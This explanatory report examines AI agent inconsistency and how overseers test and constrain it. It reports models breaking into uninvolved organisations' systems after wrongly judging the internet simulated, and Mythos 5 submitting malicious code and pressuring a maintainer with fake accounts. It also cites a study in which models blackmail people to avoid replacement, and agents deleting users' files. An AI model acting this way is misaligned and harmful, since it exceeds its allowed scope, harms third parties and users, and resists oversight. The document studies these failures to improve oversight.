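One of Anthropic's incidents shows how a single record can mislead. An internal research model lost access to its assigned target, tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model then broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations. Eventually it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Someone reading only this record might conclude that the model had made an unlucky mistake and that it could be relied on to stop once it recognised a real company.

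The replays suggest that the model's mistake was typical and that its decision to stand down was unusual. When Anthropic replayed the stretch in which the model weighed the evidence, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic replayed the end of the run for up to ten actions, the model stood down in only 5.5% of attempts.

The model might still have stopped often in a longer run. If each further stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

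### Changing the evidence

To investigate causes, researchers change something in the history before they replay it. The table shows the results for the internal research model.

| Change to the history | Model stood down within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details look fictional | 0% |
| Added reasoning: neutral sentence | 14% |
| Added reasoning: the environment is simulated | 0% |
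| Added reasoning: the environment is real | 100% |

The model evidently stopped because it had recognised a real company. The neutral sentence is a control, and the 14% result for it suggests that interrupting the model's reasoning may itself have a small effect.

Claude Mythos 5 responded differently. At one point in its run, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without that evidence, the model acted outside its test environment in about 45% of replays. When the tool output included an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

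The timing of a reminder also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder. An auditor who finds a reminder in a log therefore can't assume it still had much influence several turns later.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concerns the most severe of its cases, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that case from a summary of the model's earlier work, which agents on long tasks use to save space in the prompt. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected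 with the test, and simulated all the tools so that the replays could harm nobody.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

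Asking a model what it would do, or whether an action is harmful, is therefore a poor substitute for watching it act. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note.

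These experiments have a limitation that is hard to remove, which is that the replays were simulations, so a model that justified an attack by saying it was in a simulation was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but they suspect this was partly because it noticed that it might be in an alignment test.

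Anthropic also built a new simulated task that has no permitted solution and doesn't start from a history of misconduct. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model recognises that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 had called real people simulated during the original incident.

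### Does a stated reason explain the action?

Anthropic first attributed the break-ins largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because the models had written this in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that interpretation and acknowledged that it shouldn't have relied solely on the models' stated beliefs. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the tool outputs from the incident one at a time, judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1%. It could recognise the evidence, but during the task it almost always explained it away or ignored it.

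Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain of reasoning is not enough to explain a model's decision, because the model could have reached the same decision by many others. They tested whether a stated reason affects an action by removing sentences from a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. They used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person to avoid being replaced. For each of four open models, they took 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence.

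They sorted the outcomes into six types, from explicit blackmail to acceptance. If $p_{\text{with}}(a)$ and $p_{\text{without}}(a)$ are the chances of outcome $a$ with and without a sentence, the sentence's importance is

$$\sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}.$$

The measure is 0 if removing the sentence changes nothing. Models often restate an idea after the sentence that expressed it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea did not appear in the rest of the reasoning.

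Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points in the chance of blackmail if blackmail and no blackmail were equally likely. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. An auditor who quoted the line about survival as the motive would probably have been quoting a rationalisation.

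This shows that the sentences had little effect, but the models may still have had such a motive, because something a model never writes down can still influence it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied progressively longer parts of each into a prompt that didn't contain the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. An auditor may therefore be unable to find a single step where such a run went wrong.

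The same study gives a reason for caution about edited replays. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand or copied from other contexts usually changed the blackmail rate very little, while sentences with the intended meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit their reasoning. So if an agent carries on despite evidence added in a replay, the replay could understate how much that evidence would matter if the agent had come across it naturally. This is less of a concern for Anthropic's additions to the research model's reasoning, which moved the stand-down rate from 0% to 100%.

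## What reduces inconsistency, and does that make oversight easier?

People can try to reduce an agent's inconsistency by writing fuller instructions, letting the agent ask questions, comparing several runs before accepting a result, keeping parts of the procedure the same across runs, or retraining the model. Each method has drawbacks, and a more consistent agent isn't always easier to oversee.

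### Fuller instructions

A more detailed instruction leaves the agent fewer choices to make during the run. If the administrator writes, "Delete nightly backups more than seven days old and leave everything else alone," the agent no longer has to decide what "old" means or whether the archive counts as a backup.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested this remedy on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They ran each task three times, then rewrote the instructions to state what the automatic grader would check. In two other conditions, an agent that failed could retry up to five times, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user about what was wrong. Each cell in the table gives pass@1 followed by pass^3.

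| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 57.6%, 45.4% | 70.2%, 61.2% | 50.8%, 35.7% |
| Fuller instructions | 68.1%, 57.6% | 73.1%, 67.3% | 55.5%, 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 64.5%, 55.7% | 73.2%, 66.8% | 62.3%, 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 73.0%, 63.2% | 77.4%, 70.6% | 72.7%, 63.4% |

Fuller instructions raised pass^3 for all three models, but mainly because the agents succeeded more often, rather than because their results varied less between runs. The gap between pass@1 and pass^3, which comes entirely from tasks with mixed results, shrank from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude, but grew from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi. A fuller instruction probably helps largely by correcting a misreading that the agent would otherwise repeat in every run, so that it passes every time on a task it used to fail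 every time.

The researchers knew what to add to the prompt because they could read the grader's code. An administrator has no such code to read and may not realise that the prompt should mention the archive. Models also miss some requirements when a prompt states many.

Yagubyan concludes from the office tasks that consistency depends more on the quality of the specification than on the choice of model, but the averages don't clearly support that ranking. Tool sequences were 0.10 less similar on ambiguous tasks than on the others, while the most and least consistent models differed by 0.21.

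### Clarifying questions

If the agent asks for a missing detail, the person doesn't have to foresee it. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. Agents worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user who knew the full one. In the third condition, the prompt required the agents to ask the user questions.

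Asking questions raised the share of tasks solved by up to 74% relative to working from the short description alone. When they could ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

Unless prompted to ask questions, the models almost never did. In a second experiment, agents received a full or a short description at random and could choose whether to ask. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the short descriptions. When the prompt called questions critical to success, that figure fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions for only 3% of the full descriptions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. With the strongest prompt, Llama asked questions for 93% of the full descriptions, so whether it asked was almost no help in telling if something was missing.

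Questions also take up the user's time. When required to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, yet they gained nearly the same amount of information. Claude explored the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which types of information most affect success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask more useful questions.

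Real users may be less helpful than the simulated one. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) based three kinds of simulated user on real conversations with programming agents, for a benchmark of 341 games, websites and small apps. Asking users questions improved both the written requirements and the resulting code. Exchanges with expert users were short and efficient, but those with vague users were long and yielded little. Some users changed their requirements in later rounds, so questions at the start could not have settled everything.

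The timing of a question matters as well. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe the value of a missing fact with the bound

$$V(t)\le V(0)\,\big(1-C(t)\big),$$

where $V(t)$ is the value of learning the fact at point $t$ in the run, and $C(t)$ is the share of actions up to then that depended on it. They tested the idea by giving agents the missing information at fixed points. The table shows pass@3 on a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, where "input" means which data to use.

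| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that learns its goal a third of the way through a run has already lost most of the benefit of learning it. According to the study's abstract, any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the detailed results are less uniform. On software repair tasks, agents that learned a missing constraint after 90% of the run still had a pass@3 of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned it. Some of the groups were also very small.

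In the disk-space example, the answer to "Is this archive the only copy?" keeps its full value until the deadline, when the agent deletes the archive, and has none afterward. But the formula counts every action equally, so if the deletion is one of six actions, the bound allows the answer to keep up to five sixths of its value.

Gulati and colleagues also ran three models for 100 sessions each and let them decide when to ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent that asks only sometimes can be less consistent than one that never asks, because some runs then follow the user's answer and others follow a guess. Semantic collapse also limits how much asking can help, because an agent that always settles on one reading of the task has no obvious reason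 to ask about another.

### Agreement between runs

An overseer can also run the agent several times and compare the results. In Aman Mehta's 8,000 runs on document questions, models were less accurate on questions where their actions varied more between runs. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where a model used at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more.

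Part of the gap arises because hard questions make agents both less accurate and less consistent. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta still found a clear link between consistency and accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro and a weak one for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The link disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because the model answered most questions correctly and consistently.

If $k$ runs give answers $r_1,\dots,r_k$, their agreement is the share that gave the most common answer:

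$$s=\max_a \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[r_i=a].$$

A vote accepts the most common answer however low $s$ is, while an agreement rule accepts it only if $s$ is high enough and otherwise leaves the question to a person. The table compares a vote of three runs with a rule that requires all three to agree. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | One run correct | Vote of three correct | All three agree | Correct when all agree | Share of single-run errors on questions where runs disagree |
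|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 38% |

Voting raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. If Claude had had the same 81.5% chance of answering each question correctly, a vote of three would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right only 82.2% of the time because voting removes errors that vary from run to run, and Claude's wrong answers tended to recur on the same questions.

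The agreement rule raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models but left 38% to 46% of the questions for a person to handle. With Llama, checking the 46% of questions where the runs disagreed would expose 74% of the errors. With Gemini, checking 35% of the questions would expose 38% of the errors, hardly better than picking questions at random.

Agreement was still a better warning of a wrong answer than the model's stated confidence. Mehta compared the two by the probability that a wrong answer looks more doubtful than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Across the three models compared, agreement scored 0.65 to 0.74 and stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55.

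Repeated runs also make comparisons between models more reliable. When Mehta ranked the four models by accuracy using one randomly drawn run per question, 29.3% of the rankings differed from the ranking based on all ten runs. Llama and Gemini were only 1.5 points apart, and models further apart would change order less often.

Comparing three runs triples the computing cost and takes up a person's time. On tasks with several acceptable results, much of that time may go to harmless differences. Suppose the disk-space agent, with its 60/30/10 split between the three products, runs three times on separate copies of the machine. All three runs would deliver the same product only 24% of the time, and about two thirds of the alarms would concern only the cut-off date. A majority vote on whether to delete the archive would lower the risk of deleting it from 10% to 2.8% without raising any alarms.

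Sometimes the overseer needs to know that runs disagree. If 60% of agents measure trading volume in dollars and 40% in shares, three runs will include both measures 72% of the time, and a careful reader will learn that the question has two answers. With a majority vote, the overseer would see only the measure that won.

### Fixed procedures and tools

Removing randomness from the model's output gives mixed results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with temperature 0 and batch-invariant software on three smaller models. Removing randomness raised pass^3 from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL. When each model also had to reuse one written plan in every run, pass^3 rose back to 21.9% for Qwen3-VL and fell back to 16.9% for UI-TARS.

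Some inconsistency comes from the computer environment, which can change even if the model doesn't. Cosmetic changes to the test environment lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. An agent that follows a rigid plan may adapt less well to such changes.

Plans based on earlier attempts worked better for some models. The researchers collected runs with fuller instructions, marked which had succeeded, and had a model write a plan from them. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 had risen from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after one round and was slightly below its starting point after two. The researchers suspect that the model reviewing the runs couldn't see some of Claude's changes because Claude prefers to solve tasks with code. The method also requires someone to know which earlier runs were right.

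Another approach is to take the delicate part of the job away from the model. In *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026), a post on sklar.rocks, the engineer Steven Sklar recommends giving agents tested programs that do the same thing every time. The administrator's company could supply a tool that deletes nightly backups older than a given number of days and can't touch any other folder. The agent might still choose seven days in one run and fourteen in another, but if it can delete files only through this tool, it can't destroy the archive.

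Someone has to write and test such a tool, and it covers only tasks they anticipated. A mistake in it would also affect every run that uses it.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also reward consistency directly. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* presents a training method that starts from the history $h$ an agent has accumulated and asks how much two independent continuations would disagree:

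$$U(h)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,d(a_t,a'_t)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ and $a'_t$ are the two continuations' actions at step $t$, and $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight. The distance $d$ is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The researchers trained a small network to predict $U$ from the history, then trained the agent with rewards for low predicted disagreement. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes its task.

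The experiments tested small Qwen models in eight settings across two benchmarks, τ²-bench and ToolSandbox. The main measure of inconsistency was the standard deviation of a progress score divided by its mean. This ratio fell in seven of the eight settings, by up to 50.5%, and the agents' final progress improved in all eight.

Dividing by the mean makes some of these gains look larger than they are. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on τ²-bench, the measure fell by 30.9%, but the average score also rose from 0.200 to 0.274. Multiplying the average measure by the average score suggests the spread shrank by only about 6%, but this is a rough estimate for a small set of tasks.

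The measure rose in only one setting, where the training had reinforced failure. On one task, average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The runs became more alike, but the measure rose because the mean fell faster than the spread. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers also directly compared the actions in repeated runs. Disagreement fell by 52.8% on ToolSandbox but didn't fall on τ²-bench.

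An agent that always failed in the same way would earn the full consistency reward. The researchers think they avoided this because they started with agents that already made progress. When they mixed in a reward for progress, both consistency and performance got worse, possibly because most steps earned almost none of it. In one case, ordinary training on successful examples improved performance more, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on τ²-bench from 11.2% to 25.0%, compared with 12.5% for the consistency reward.

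### When consistency helps an overseer

A consistent agent needs fewer tests. If an agent deletes the archive in one run out of ten, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. If it deletes the archive every time, one run is enough. Developers can then reproduce the fault immediately, and one run after a repair shows whether the agent still deletes the archive in that situation. With the one-in-ten agent, they would need another 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault if the repair had failed.

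When an agent is less inconsistent, its behavior in use is also closer to its behavior in testing. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that differences between the systems produced by repeated training runs make safety validation harder.

These benefits depend on testing the right situation and recognising the fault. If the test folder contains no archive, a consistent agent passes every time and the tester learns nothing about what the agent would do with one. The same is true if the folder contains an archive but the tester doesn't know it matters.

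Consistency can be a disadvantage when a model is wrong, because disagreement between runs might have been the only warning. Mehta classed a question as consistently wrong if a model used at most two sequences of actions and its most common answer was incorrect. The share of such questions ranged from 5.5% for Llama to 10% for Claude, even though Claude was more accurate overall. They made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. An overseer who relied on variation between runs to detect errors would therefore miss more of them with Claude.

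Some of these errors came from the scoring. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the cases scored as consistently wrong were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". The other 70% were real mistakes.

A consistent error also recurs wherever the same situation arises. Suppose 1,000 administrators each keep their only archive among the backups and give the agent the same instruction. An agent that deletes the archive in one run out of ten destroys about 100 archives, while one that always deletes it destroys all 1,000 unless someone reports the problem and the provider stops it in time. Using several agents helps less than it might seem, because different models often make the same default choice, and agents that read each other's work can come to the same choice by copying each other.

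Variety is useful on open tasks, where a person may want several designs or analyses to choose from. It can also help when only one answer is right. In Mehta's experiment, a model sometimes used at least four different sequences of actions across its ten runs on one of the hardest questions. In 39% of those cases, at least one run was correct. Someone who could recognise the right answer would have been better off with these runs than with ten that all gave the same wrong answer. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* leaves open when developers should preserve such variety and when they should remove it.

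Overseers can get some of the benefits of both variety and consistency by finding where runs make different choices and then constraining the choices that matter. They could try many runs, wordings and models in a test environment. If some runs delete an archive, for example, they could put deletion behind a restricted tool before anyone uses the agent and leave its other choices free.

### Does the method matter if the result is right?

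Sklar argues that software must produce an exact result but that there is no single correct way to reach it. Programmers have always written working applications in different languages and styles, so variation in how an agent works needn't worry anyone who can check its output. This argument is persuasive for many tasks, because if a program passes thorough tests, it rarely matters which file the agent read first.

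In the disk-space example, runs 1 and 2 support the argument because they delete the same files by different methods. The argument fails for run 4, which deleted the archive. If the administrator checks only that at least 30 GB is free and that the last week's backups are still there, all four runs pass. Checking for the archive as well would catch run 4, but only after the archive was gone.

Checking results is enough only if the check covers every effect that matters and someone can undo the damage when the check fails. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to save money on a phone plan and cancels it. A check that the bill went down would pass. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, an agent that is asked to edit a server's settings to create an account with limited privileges also turns on password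 logins for the whole server, which makes the server easier to attack.

Harm can also come from a step unrelated to the task. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files in Codex. Most often, the model tried to set up a temporary directory by changing the setting that points to the user's home directory, then deleted the home directory by mistake. This happened mainly when users had given the agent full access and turned off its protections. A run that reached the same result in a different way would have done no damage.

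A tester checking for such effects has to decide which ones count. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in programming agents, counts an outcome as unintended if, among other conditions, the instruction didn't explicitly request it and a careful agent could have completed the task without it. Deleting temporary files that the task created can be acceptable, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder is not. The benchmark also excludes trivial outcomes. Losing the archive might be trivial if a second copy exists, but a checker that inspects only the disk can't determine whether one does.

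Some software makes damage reversible, so users can give agents more freedom. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The agent can also save snapshots and return to them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents detected the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agents treated the changes as serving the goal, but the user could still reject them.

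With such a system, the administrator could look through the pending deletions and find the archive, whichever method the agent had used. The changes would free no disk space until the administrator accepted them. A file system also can't hold back an email, a payment or an attack on someone else's server, so for these the overseer still has to restrict the method or approve each step in advance.
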